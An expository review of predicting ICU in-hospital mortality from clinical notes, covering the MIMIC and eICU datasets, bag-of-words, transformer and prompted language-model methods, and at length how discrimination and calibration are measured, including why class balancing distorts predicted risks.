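# Discrimination and calibration in ICU mortality prediction from clinical notes

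## The prediction task, the notes and the two demands

An intensive care unit (ICU) monitors and treats critically ill patients around the clock. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* (Johnson, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2016) traces many of the ICU's predecessors to the late 1950s, when hospitals set up units to support the breathing of patients in a polio epidemic. ICUs have the highest death rate of any kind of hospital unit. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) puts it at 10% to 29%, depending on the patients' age and illness.

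In-hospital mortality prediction means estimating, early in an ICU stay, the probability that the patient will die before leaving the hospital. The outcome includes deaths on an ordinary ward after the patient has left the ICU, which are common enough to matter. In MIMIC-III, a public database of patients from one Boston hospital, 8.5% of adult ICU stays ended in death in the unit, while 11.5% of adult hospital admissions ended in death before discharge (Johnson, Pollard et al., 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*).

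Hospitals have estimated this risk for decades with severity scores, which use no free text. The Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS) dates from 1984. Its second version adds up weighted points for 17 variables from the first 24 hours, such as age, blood pressure and type of admission, and converts the total into a probability of death with a logistic formula. The fourth version of the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) is a logistic regression on measurements, chronic illnesses, treatments and the admission diagnosis from the same 24 hours. Hospitals use its averaged predictions to compare their results with those of other hospitals.

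### When the prediction happens, and for whom

A model needs a fixed prediction time and may use only what was recorded before it. Most studies choose 24 or 48 hours after ICU admission. Harutyunyan and colleagues chose 48 hours in a benchmark that many later teams have adopted, reasoning that a longer window shows whether a patient is getting better or worse.

The choice also determines which patients the model covers. The benchmark excludes every stay shorter than 48 hours, which removes patients who died on the first day or recovered quickly. Together with a few smaller exclusions, this cuts the number of ICU stays from 42,276 to 21,139, of which 13.23% ended in death.

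Some studies leave a gap between the last data the model sees and the first death that counts. In *Learning Tasks for Multitask Learning* (2018), a model with 24 hours of data predicts deaths from hour 36 onwards, and a model with 48 hours of data predicts deaths from hour 72. The gap presumably excludes deaths that were already under way when the data ended. The study also counts an order not to resuscitate, or to give comfort care only, as equivalent to death, because treatment changes after such an order and staff may no longer be able to act on a risk estimate.

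The share of patients who die, called the base rate, depends on these decisions. It is usually about 10%, but it can vary widely even within a single group. *Unstructured clinical notes within the 24 hours since admission* (Mahbub, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) covers 33,740 adults who had survived their first 24 hours. Of these, 502 (1.5%) died within two days of admission and 3,877 (11.5%) within 30 days. Accuracy is a poor measure of a model when the base rate is this low, because at 10% a model that predicts survival for every patient is 90% accurate but identifies none of the patients who die.

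### The notes and where researchers get them

Much of an ICU record is numbers, such as heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results, and the rest is prose. Nurses typically summarize their shift, and the responsible physician dictates a discharge summary of the whole hospital stay when the patient leaves, according to *Notes* (2011), a guide to an earlier MIMIC release from PhysioNet, the online repository that distributes the MIMIC databases. Physicians also write a note at admission and then progress notes, usually daily. Radiologists write a report on each X-ray or scan, so their number and timing depend on what imaging the patient needs.

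The types of note differ considerably in number and length. Liu, Capurro and colleagues, in *Uncovering Variations in Clinical Notes for NLP Modeling*, counted about 1.05 million nursing notes in MIMIC-III, averaging 156 words, and 142,000 physician notes, averaging 849. The 522,000 radiology reports averaged 203 words. Discharge summaries were the rarest, at 60,000, and the longest, averaging 1,402 words. Only a small part of this text is available to a model at the 24-hour mark, when Mahbub and colleagues found an average of 3.8 notes per patient. They left out discharge summaries, which are written after the outcome and often state it.

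According to the MIMIC documentation, discharge summaries and reports on electrocardiograms and heart ultrasounds in MIMIC-III have a date but no time of day. Anyone enforcing a strict 24- or 48-hour limit has to drop these notes or guess when they were written.

Most of the relevant data come from three public databases: MIMIC-III, its successor MIMIC-IV, and eICU. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the second. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes the third, whose data come from hospitals that use a remote-monitoring service run by Philips. The figures below come from these papers.

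| Database | Hospitals | Years | Died before discharge | Notes available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | One, in Boston | 2001–2012 | 11.5% of adult admissions | Nursing and physician notes, radiology and other test reports, discharge summaries |
| MIMIC-IV (version 2.2) | The same one | 2008–2019 | 11.6% of ICU admissions | Discharge summaries and radiology reports |
| eICU | 208 across the United States | 2014–2015 | 9.0% of unit stays | Only text that staff picked from drop-down menus |

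The notes available in each database, shown in the last column, limit what researchers can test. MIMIC-IV is newer and larger than MIMIC-III. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports, but no nursing or physician notes. Researchers who want to study what bedside staff wrote on the first day therefore have to use MIMIC-III, which covers patients treated at one hospital between 2001 and 2012.

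eICU would be the natural place to check whether a model works elsewhere, since the Boston hospital does not take part in the Philips service and the two sets of patients are independent. Its curators removed the free-text notes to protect privacy, however, so a model that reads notes has nothing to read there. MIMIC-IV is a weaker check on MIMIC-III than its separate name suggests. The two cover the same hospital and overlap from 2008 to 2012, and because MIMIC-IV has new patient identifiers, a researcher cannot match patients across them. The curators have released a subset of MIMIC-III without the shared patients for studies that need a clean split.

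Clinical notes seem to be worth using. In *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025) trained one model on the first 48 hours of notes in MIMIC-III and another on the vital signs and similar measurements from the same hours. They compared the models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died scored higher than a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). On 2,448 test stays, the notes model reached 0.876, the measurements model 0.855, and a combination of the two 0.891. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gain from combining them is probably real but modest.

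### From text to a score

The simplest method treats a note as a bag of words. First, the program builds a vocabulary from the training notes; Mahbub and colleagues settled on 5,000 words and two-word phrases. Each term in a note then gets a weight called TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its basic form the weight is

tf-idf = (times the term occurs in the note) × log(N / n),

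where N is the number of notes in the collection and n is the number that contain the term. Suppose there are 10,000 notes. A word that occurs in 9,000 of them gets a multiplier of about 0.1, and a word that occurs in 100 gets 4.6, so rare and specific words count for more.

Logistic regression then learns one coefficient per term from patients whose outcome is known. For a new patient, it multiplies each weight by its coefficient, adds the products to a constant, and converts the sum z into a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). In an invented example, the constant is −2.2, which alone gives a risk of 10%. If "unresponsive" adds 1.0 and "weaned" (off the ventilator) subtracts 0.4, the sum is −1.6 and the risk is 17%. In Mahbub and colleagues' model, "herniation", "metastatic" and "unresponsive" were among the strongest predictors of death, while "unremarkable", "normal" and "weaned" predicted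 survival. The method is appealing largely because anyone can inspect such a list, but it ignores word order beyond adjacent pairs.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, takes context into account. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. Each layer updates every token's numbers using those of the other tokens, so "arrest" gets different numbers after "cardiac" than after "growth". The numbers for an extra token at the start serve as a summary of the whole text, and a small final layer converts them into a probability.

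Developers first train the network on large amounts of unlabelled text, for instance by having it fill in missing words. They then fine-tune it on notes from patients with known outcomes, adjusting its internal weights to reduce the prediction error. Bakumenko and colleagues did this with 10,978 ICU stays.

Fine-tuning appears to matter more than architecture. When Bakumenko and colleagues froze the transformer's weights and trained only a logistic regression on its summaries, AUROC fell from 0.876 to 0.831. Mahbub and colleagues also used a frozen transformer, and it predicted deaths within two days less well than the bag of words, at 0.837 against 0.864. Their transformer was also limited to 512 tokens at a time, so they cut the notes into blocks and averaged the results. The newer model used by Bakumenko and colleagues accepts 8,192 tokens at once.

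The third method skips training on outcomes. A user gives a general-purpose language model the notes and an instruction, such as a request for the probability that this patient will die in hospital. The score can be the number the model writes or the probability it assigns internally to the word "yes". The user can also include a few past patients and their outcomes in the prompt; without such examples, the prediction is called zero-shot.

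*LCD Benchmark* (2024) compared this approach with trained models on a related task, predicting death within 30 days of leaving hospital from MIMIC-IV discharge notes. The language model GPT-4 had an F1 score of 32.2%, and the best trained model had 28.9%. F1 combines the share of flagged patients who die with the share of deaths that the model flags. Both scores are low, and human experts also found the task hard. Because these patients left hospital alive, the result is only loosely informative about deaths during the stay.

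### Two demands on the score

Every method outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each patient, and these numbers should meet two separate requirements, discrimination and calibration.

Discrimination is the demand that patients who die get higher scores than patients who survive. The notes model of Bakumenko and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.876 on its test stays. This means that in about 88 of 100 randomly chosen pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the model gives the higher score to the patient who died. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged.

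Calibration requires that predicted risks match observed death rates. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of death, about 20 of them should die. If only 8 die, the predicted risk was 2.5 times the observed rate, even if the model ranked those patients correctly relative to others.

Studies of the task have mostly reported discrimination. Harutyunyan and colleagues noted that AUROC was the most common measure in the field, and they included no formal measure of calibration in their own benchmark. They did plot predicted against actual risk, and the plots showed that logistic regression consistently overestimated the chance of death.

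Whether discrimination or calibration matters more depends on how staff use the score. Bakumenko and colleagues imagine a dashboard that ranks patients by risk after 48 hours, with thresholds that prompt a nurse or a rapid-response team to review a case. Ranking patients requires only discrimination. Setting a threshold at 20% or talking to a family about the patient's chances also requires calibration, because both assume that the predicted risk matches the proportion of such patients who die.

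This leads to three views of what a model must show before clinicians rely on it. The first is that a model should rank patients well, and its calibration can be corrected later. On this view discrimination is the hard part, because recalibration (adjusting a trained model's outputs on labelled data) can repair the risk scale but cannot put badly ordered patients in the right order. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) offers some support, though its model uses structured data and no notes. On eICU patients the model's raw risks were so inflated that its Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, where lower is better) was 0.174, compared with 0.105 for giving every patient the average risk. Recalibration on MIMIC-IV patients lowered the model's score to 0.088.

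Another view is that a model's probabilities should be correct before it is used. Its proponents can cite the same experiment, in which the corrected predictions were still too extreme in the eICU hospitals. The study concludes that each new setting would need its own recalibration. A hospital that skipped recalibration would be acting on wrong probabilities from the first day.

The most demanding view is that a score needs proof of benefit, meaning evidence that patients fare better or receive better care when staff have it. Predictions that rank patients well and are well calibrated may still change nothing, for instance if they flag patients whom staff are already worried about or for whom no further treatment exists. The 2026 study states that its ranking results do not show that an alert would change care or outcomes.

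## How discrimination and calibration are measured

All the standard measures are calculated from the risk a model predicted for each patient and whether that patient died. Suppose a model gives ten patients risks of 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the patients at 40% and 80% die. The base rate of death is 2 in 10, or 20%.

### Discrimination

To compute AUROC, take every possible pair of one patient who died and one who survived, and count the pairs in which the patient who died had the higher predicted risk:

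AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + half of the tied pairs) / (deaths × survivors).

Pairing each of the two patients who died with each of the eight survivors gives 16 pairs. The patient who died with a predicted risk of 80% ranks above all eight survivors, and the one at 40% ranks above all but the survivor at 60%. That makes 15 correctly ranked pairs out of 16, an AUROC of 0.94.

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of deaths scored above a cut-off against the share of survivors scored above it, for every possible cut-off. The area under this curve (AUROC) equals the proportion of pairs of one death and one survivor in which the patient who died has the higher score. Neither share changes if the hospital admits more survivors with the same distribution of scores, so AUROC does not depend on the base rate.

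AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged patients who die) against recall (the share of deaths that the model flags). The usual approximation ranks patients from highest to lowest risk and averages the precision at the rank of each patient who died. In the example, the patients who died rank first and third, where precision is 1/1 and 2/3, so the average is 0.83, compared with a chance level of 0.20.

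If we replace each survivor with ten copies, there are 80 survivors and two deaths. The AUROC is 150/160, still 0.94. But ten survivors at 60% now rank between the two deaths, so precision at the second death drops from 2/3 to 2/12 and the AUPRC drops to 0.58. The model ranks patients as well as before, and only the death rate has changed, from 20% to 2.4%. We can therefore use AUPRC to compare two models on the same patients, but not to compare one model across hospitals with different death rates.

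Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, reran the benchmark model of Harutyunyan and colleagues, which uses measurements but no notes. On test stays with a death rate of 11.56%, the model had an AUROC of 0.861 and an AUPRC of 0.499, the latter about four times the chance level. At the study's cut-off, the model flagged only 25.5% of the patients who died, and 61.8% of the patients it flagged died.

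Many researchers prefer AUPRC for rare outcomes because a model with a high AUROC can still miss many deaths or raise many false alarms. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They argue that AUROC measures only ranking and is not misleading about that. In their view, how many false alarms staff should accept depends on the harm of a missed death compared with a needless alert, and the rarity of death does not determine this trade-off. They object that AUPRC combines ranking with an unstated assumption about the trade-off and ignores the survivors whom the model correctly did not flag. Their argument seems right. AUROC alone would not have revealed that the benchmark model missed three quarters of the deaths, but recall at a stated cut-off shows this more directly than AUPRC.

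### Four levels of calibration

In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe four increasingly strict levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong.

Mean calibration, or calibration-in-the-large, requires only that the average predicted risk equals the base rate. The ten patients have an average predicted risk of 28% and a death rate of 20%, so the model overestimates risk on average. The observed-to-expected ratio measures the same gap by dividing the 2 observed deaths by the 2.8 expected deaths, which is the sum of the predicted risks. The result is 0.71. A ratio below 1 means overestimation, and a ratio above 1 means underestimation.

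A model's average predicted risk can differ from the observed death rate even when the test patients come from the hospital it was trained on. The benchmark model that Röösli and colleagues reran predicted an average risk of 10.4% for test patients from its own hospital, and 11.6% of them died. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues consider this comparison irrelevant when the test and training patients come from the same population, because they expect the averages to match.

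Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In *Calibration Belt for Quality-of-Care Assessment Based on Dichotomous Outcomes*, Finazzi, Poole and colleagues (2011) applied an Italian mortality model to 194 patients of one ICU. The model predicted 33% mortality and 32% died, an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.96. But more patients died than predicted in the low-risk groups, and fewer in the high-risk groups.

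Weak calibration adds a condition on spread. A model can be right on average and still give risks that are too close to 0 and 1, or too bunched around the base rate. To check this, analysts fit a logistic regression with death as the outcome and the model's own prediction as the only input:

log-odds of death = a + b × (log-odds of the predicted risk),

where the log-odds of a risk p is log(p / (1 − p)). The coefficient b is the calibration slope, and its target is 1. Suppose a is 0 and b is 0.5. Then 25% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% die, and 75% of those with a predicted risk of 90%. The predictions were too extreme. A slope above 1 means that they were too cautious.

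The calibration intercept comes from the same regression with b fixed at 1, and is ideally 0. For the ten patients it is −0.61, which means multiplying each patient's odds of death by 0.54. This correction lowers a risk of 80% to 69%, a risk of 10% to 6%, and the average predicted risk to 20%. The slope for the ten patients is 1.7, which would mean the predictions are not spread out enough, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 4, so with only two deaths the estimate is close to useless.

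By "calibration", most people mean moderate calibration. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* defines a model as calibrated if P(death | predicted risk = r) = r for every r. It also notes that each level of calibration implies the ones below it. The reverse does not hold, and a model with a calibration slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 can still be miscalibrated for mid-range predictions.

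The calibration plot, also called a reliability diagram, is the tool for checking moderate calibration. It plots the observed death rate against predicted risk, so a well-calibrated model follows the diagonal. The older method sorts patients into groups, usually ten of equal size, and plots one point per group. If the example's ten patients are split into two groups, the six with predicted risks of 20% or less have an average predicted risk of 11.7% and all survive, while the four with higher risks average 52.5% and half die. The newer method fits a smooth curve to the individual patients' data, which avoids grouping patients with very different risks. The benchmark model's plot at its own hospital showed slight underestimation at low risks and overestimation at high ones.

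Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be correct for every possible combination of inputs, a goal that Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues call utopian. Nobody could check it for a model that uses clinical notes, because no two patients have the same notes and there is therefore no group of identical patients in which to count deaths.

### Reducing the plot to one number

Researchers often want a single figure in place of a plot, and the most common one in machine learning is the expected calibration error:

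ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |average predicted risk in group g − observed death rate in group g|,

where n_g is the number of patients in the group and N the total. The result depends on the groups. If all ten patients form one group, the ECE is the gap between 28% and 20%, or 0.08. Five groups of two, in order of risk, give 0.14. Ten groups of one give 0.24. A paper that reports an ECE without the grouping has therefore left out something a reader needs.

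Even a perfect model does not get an ECE of 0 on real data, because death rates in finite groups vary by chance. In a simulation of 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people each, reported in the 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, the correct probabilities had an average ECE of 0.033. Adding or subtracting 4 percentage points at random raised it only to 0.036, so ECE barely distinguished the correct probabilities from the altered ones.

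ECE can also hide large errors when most patients are at low risk. For example, a model might predict a 5% risk for 90% of patients, of whom 5% die, and a 60% risk for the other 10%, of whom 40% die. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which looks excellent, but the model overestimates risk by 20 percentage points for the patients about whom staff are likely to be making decisions.

A model can also have a perfect ECE without being able to distinguish between patients. If it gives all ten patients a risk of 20%, they form a single group whose predicted risk and death rate are both 20%, so the ECE is 0. All 16 pairs are now ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. Calibration and discrimination therefore cannot substitute for each other.

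Critical care has an older summary, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. It sorts patients into groups, usually ten, and adds up

(observed deaths − expected deaths)² / (n_g × r_g × (1 − r_g))

over the groups, where r_g is the average predicted risk in the group. A large total produces a small p-value, which researchers take as a sign of poor calibration.

The total grows with the number of patients, even when the miscalibration is the same. A group of 100 with an average predicted risk of 20%, of whom 24 die, contributes 4² / 16 = 1. A group of 1,000 with the same predicted risk and death rate contributes 40² / 160 = 10. With ten groups of new patients, a total above about 18 is significant at the 5% level, so two such groups of 1,000 would be enough to reach significance.

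*Assessing the calibration of mortality benchmarks in critical care* (2007) measured this effect in simulated ICU data where observed and predicted mortality differed by only 0.4%. The test was significant in 10% of datasets with 5,000 patients, 34% of those with 10,000 and 100% of those with 50,000. Conversely, a poorly calibrated model can pass the test when there are too few patients to detect the problem.

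The result also depends on how patients are grouped. One version of the test uses groups of equal size and another uses equal intervals of risk. In *Performance of critical care prognostic scoring systems in low and middle-income countries*, a review of ICU scores, all 82 evaluations that reported calibration used this test, and 35 did not specify the version. Of the 82, 49 reported a p-value above 0.05. Without the sample sizes, it is hard to know how many of those 49 evaluations involved well-calibrated models and how many had too few patients for the test to detect poor calibration.

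Even a correct p-value from the test does not show whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk, or at which predicted risks it does so. Both papers by Van Calster and colleagues advise against the test. Finazzi and colleagues proposed replacing it with a calibration belt, a smooth calibration curve with a confidence band around it. For the ICU with 194 patients, the test showed only that the model was miscalibrated. The 95% belt showed that the miscalibration was at predicted risks above 83%, where fewer patients died than the model predicted.

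### The Brier score

The Brier score combines discrimination and calibration in one number. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 for death and 0 for survival. For the ten patients it is 0.0955. About three quarters of that comes from two patients, the survivor with a predicted risk of 60% and the patient who died with a predicted risk of 40%. Each adds 0.36 to the sum of squared differences, which is 0.955.

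For patients sorted into groups with the same predicted risk, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the death rate in each group. It measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's death rate and the base rate. It rises as the model separates patients into groups whose death rates differ more. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it doesn't depend on the model.

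The Brier score can be split this way for the ten patients by grouping them into five pairs in order of predicted risk and giving both members of each pair their average risk. The last two pairs become 35%, 35% and 70%, 70%. Reliability is then 0.023, resolution 0.060 and uncertainty 0.160, so the Brier score is 0.023 − 0.060 + 0.160 = 0.123. The original predictions had a better score, 0.0955, because in each of the last two pairs the model had given the higher risk to the patient who died, and averaging removed that difference.

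A low Brier score does not guarantee good calibration, because good resolution can outweigh poor reliability. In *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour*, a study of psychiatric inpatients, one model had a better Brier score than another (0.141 against 0.191) but a worse ECE (0.118 against 0.099). The confidence intervals for the ECE overlap considerably, so the reversal may be partly due to chance, but the model with the better Brier score also had a calibration slope of 2.69, far from the target of 1.

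A low base rate can also make the Brier score small even when a model is badly calibrated. In the study by Mahbub and colleagues, 1.5% of patients died within two days. A model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have a Brier score of 0.0149, and one that gave every patient the true base rate would score 0.0147. The scores are almost the same, although the first model predicts no deaths and there were 502. A language model that assigns a low risk to nearly every patient can get a small Brier score for the same reason.

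The scaled Brier score is a partial remedy. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the Brier score from assigning every patient the base rate. It is 0 for a model that does only as well as the base rate and 1 for perfect predictions. On eICU patients, the event-graph model's inflated raw risks have a scaled score of −0.66, and its recalibrated risks have a score of 0.16.

The table gives each measure for the ten patients, first with the model's predictions and then with a risk of 20% for everyone.

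| Measure | Model's predictions | 20% for everyone | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUPRC | 0.83 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Calibration intercept | −0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1.7 | Cannot be computed | 1 |
| ECE (five pairs; one group for the constant risk) | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0955 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Scaled Brier score | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |

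### How many deaths a calibration curve needs

Ten patients are enough to illustrate the measures but too few to test a model, and many published tests are also too small. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, cite a surgical mortality score whose reported AUROC of 0.95 was based on 155 patients, eight of whom died. They tested six published models on repeated samples from a large database of British general-practice patients, with between 5 and 1,000 events per sample. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. For a calibration curve, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues recommend at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without.

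Most ICU patients survive, so a sample with 200 deaths requires about 2,000 patients at a mortality rate of 10% and more than 13,000 at 1.5%.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, regard such rules only as a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread. Their example is a model for deterioration in patients admitted with covid-19, 43% of whom deteriorated. They simulated 100 studies in which the model's probabilities were exactly right, drew a calibration curve for each, and examined how much the curves varied.

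| Patients | Events | Typical spread of the curves |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 percentage points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 points |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 points |

With 200 events, a perfectly calibrated model could still appear to be off by enough to matter in patient care. Riley and colleagues settled on 949 patients, the number needed for the calibration slope, although the AUROC needed only 347. Testing whether a model ranks patients well takes considerably fewer patients than testing whether its probabilities are right, which may be one reason ranking results are so much more common. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, also found sample sizes from simulation more reliable than rules of thumb.

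*Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) gives a worked example in which the precision requirement for the calibration slope raised the sample from 522 patients to 1,181. The expected gain in net benefit, a measure of how good the resulting decisions are, was only 8.8%, and the paper recommends 522. That is reasonable for a study that only has to decide whether to use a model at one threshold, but less so if doctors will quote the risks to families, because the whole calibration curve then matters.

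By these standards, Bakumenko and colleagues' test set for the notes model is medium-sized. If its 2,448 stays had the same death rate as the benchmark's test set, they included about 280 deaths. That is enough for a rough calibration curve overall, but probably not for a precise one above a predicted risk of 50%, where there are few patients.

### What to report

The 2024 guidance evaluates 32 measures against two criteria. First, a measure should be proper, meaning that incorrect probabilities cannot score better on average than the correct ones. Second, it should either assess only statistical performance or explicitly weigh the consequences of errors, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures meet both criteria and 14 meet one. Only F1, which *LCD Benchmark* used to compare GPT-4 with trained models, meets neither.

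The simulation in the guidance shows how improper measures can mislead. At a decision threshold of 10%, the correct probabilities had a classification accuracy of 0.408. A version that pushed every risk below 50% towards zero and every other risk towards 100% had an accuracy of 0.737, so a researcher choosing on accuracy would have picked the harmful version. Its net benefit was 0.096, against 0.231 for the correct probabilities, because it missed many people whose true risk was above the threshold.

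The final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), calls four items essential: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. The 2024 text strongly recommends that the calibration plot for a new setting show uncertainty, for example with 95% confidence intervals. It treats the slope, intercept, ECE and Brier score as acceptable additions, and it advises against AUPRC, accuracy and F1.

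Few ICU mortality studies report discrimination and calibration completely. Röösli and colleagues reported more than most, including an AUROC, a smoothed calibration plot with confidence intervals and a histogram of predicted risks, but the histogram did not separate patients who died from survivors.

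## Why a model can rank patients well and still misstate their risk

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a change that keeps patients in the same order cannot affect it. Suppose we replace every score with g of that score, where g is a strictly increasing function. For any patient who died, with score s, and any survivor, with score t, g(s) > g(t) exactly when s > t, so the pair keeps its order and AUROC stays the same.

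- If s > t, then g(s) > g(t), and the pair is still correctly ordered.
- If s = t, then g(s) = g(t), and the pair is still tied.
- If s < t, then g(s) < g(t), and the pair is still wrongly ordered.

Each pair therefore scores the same as before (1, ½ or 0), and the number of pairs is the same, so AUROC does not change. Neither does AUPRC, because precision and recall at each cut-off depend only on which patients rank above it.

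The function has to be strictly increasing because flat stretches create ties. When Bakumenko and colleagues used a step function to correct the risks from their notes model, AUROC fell from 0.876 to 0.873 and AUPRC from 0.526 to 0.473.

Squaring every predicted risk, multiplying everyone's odds of death by nine, and doubling everyone's log-odds are all strictly increasing transformations, so they leave the ranking of patients unchanged. The last two matter most here because common training practices have roughly these effects.

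### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose two models sort the same 1,000 patients into the same three bands but attach different risks to them.

| Patients | Deaths | Death rate | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 14 | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| 200 | 26 | 13% | 13% | 50% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 60% | 90% |

Pairing each of the 100 patients who died with each of the 900 survivors gives 90,000 pairs. Of these, 69,436 are correctly ordered and 16,528 are tied. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (69,436 + 8,264) / 90,000 = 0.863. The calculation uses only the order of the predicted risks, not their values, so both models have the same AUROC.

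Model A predicts 100 deaths (14 + 26 + 60), which matches the actual number. Model B predicts 330 (140 + 100 + 90). With the bands as groups, A has an ECE of 0, and B has an ECE of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.23. The Brier score is 0.060 for A and 0.119 for B. B's score is worse than the 0.090 that would result from giving all 1,000 patients the overall death rate of 10%. A team that used B and acted on any risk above 15% would act on all 1,000 patients.

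The notes model of Bakumenko and colleagues showed a similar pattern in real patients. It ranked them better than the vital-signs model did, but its raw Brier score was worse, at 0.105 against 0.075. About 11% of the test patients died, so giving every patient a risk of 11% would have scored about 0.098. The notes model's calibration intercept was −1.47, which means its predicted odds of death were more than four times too high. Its slope was 0.92, fairly close to 1, so the fault was mainly in the overall level of the risks rather than their spread.

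### A different base rate

A model's probabilities include the death rate of the patients it learned from. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of death are the product of two factors:

odds of death = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio says how much more common this patient's data are among patients who die than among survivors. Suppose the base rate was π₀ in the training data and is π where staff use the model, while the likelihood ratios are the same in both. Only the first factor is then wrong, and the correction is

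correct odds = predicted odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

If half of the training patients died, the odds of death in the training data are 1. At a real base rate of 10%, the odds are 1/9, so every predicted odds must be divided by 9. A predicted risk of 50% (odds of 1) becomes 10% (odds of 1/9), a predicted 80% (odds of 4) becomes about 31% (odds of 4/9), and a predicted 95% becomes about 68%.

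Model B's risks resemble those of a model trained on balanced classes. If model A had been trained that way, its risks of 2%, 13% and 60% would have been 16%, 57% and 93%, fairly close to B's 20%, 50% and 90%.

Multiplying every patient's odds of death by the same number does not change their ranking, so AUROC does not reveal the error. The error shows up in the calibration intercept as the logarithm of the multiplier, here log(1/9) = −2.2.

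The formula holds only if patients who die look the same in both settings and survivors do too. Suppose a second hospital has a lower death rate because its patients are less ill, and their notes show it. The model already predicts lower risks for them, so applying the formula would lower those risks a second time.

### Balancing the classes

Many researchers balance their training data so that half the patients in it died. Random undersampling does this by discarding survivors. Random oversampling duplicates the records of patients who died, and a method called SMOTE creates synthetic cases by interpolating between similar patients who died. Weighting deaths more heavily in the training loss has much the same effect.

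People usually balance the training data because a model trained on the real death rate rarely gives anyone a risk above 50%, so it flags almost nobody at a cut-off of 50%. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested balancing on 3,369 women with an ovarian tumor, which was malignant in 20% of them. Without balancing, logistic regression at a cut-off of 50% found 31% of the malignant tumors. Balancing raised this to about 70%, but so did keeping the unbalanced model and lowering its cut-off to 19%, the share of malignant tumors in the training data. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 in every case. The unbalanced model had a calibration intercept of 0.06, and the balanced ones had intercepts between −1.32 and −1.50.

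The same paper simulated 24 scenarios, with 3 to 24 predictors and event rates of 30%, 10% and 1%. Balancing did not raise the median AUROC in any of them. Recent results from real patients are mostly similar. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) retrained published models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, and balancing lowered the typical AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01.

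One of the ten was a gradient-boosting model (an ensemble of decision trees) that predicts death within 48 hours in a German ICU and updates daily. Patients died within 48 hours on 4.6% of patient-days. Undersampling lowered the model's AUROC only from 0.89 to 0.88, but it worsened the Brier score from 0.034 to 0.155. Predicting a 4.6% risk for every patient-day would give a Brier score of 0.044, less than a third of that.

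The odds formula predicts the size of these errors well. The middle column below is the logarithm of the real odds, which is the intercept the formula predicts after balancing.

| Setting | Intercept from the formula | Intercept found |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 30% events (van den Goorbergh and colleagues) | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Simulation, 10% events (same study) | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
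| Simulation, 1% events (same study) | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| Ovarian tumors, 19% malignant (same study) | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| ICU death within 48 hours, 4.6% (Andersen and colleagues) | −3.03 | −3.16 |

The agreement suggests that most of the harm, though not always all of it, is a single, predictable shift. In the ICU dataset, oversampling moved the intercept only to −0.91 but lowered the slope from 0.87 to 0.66. Presumably the trees nearly memorized the duplicated deaths, which makes predictions too extreme.

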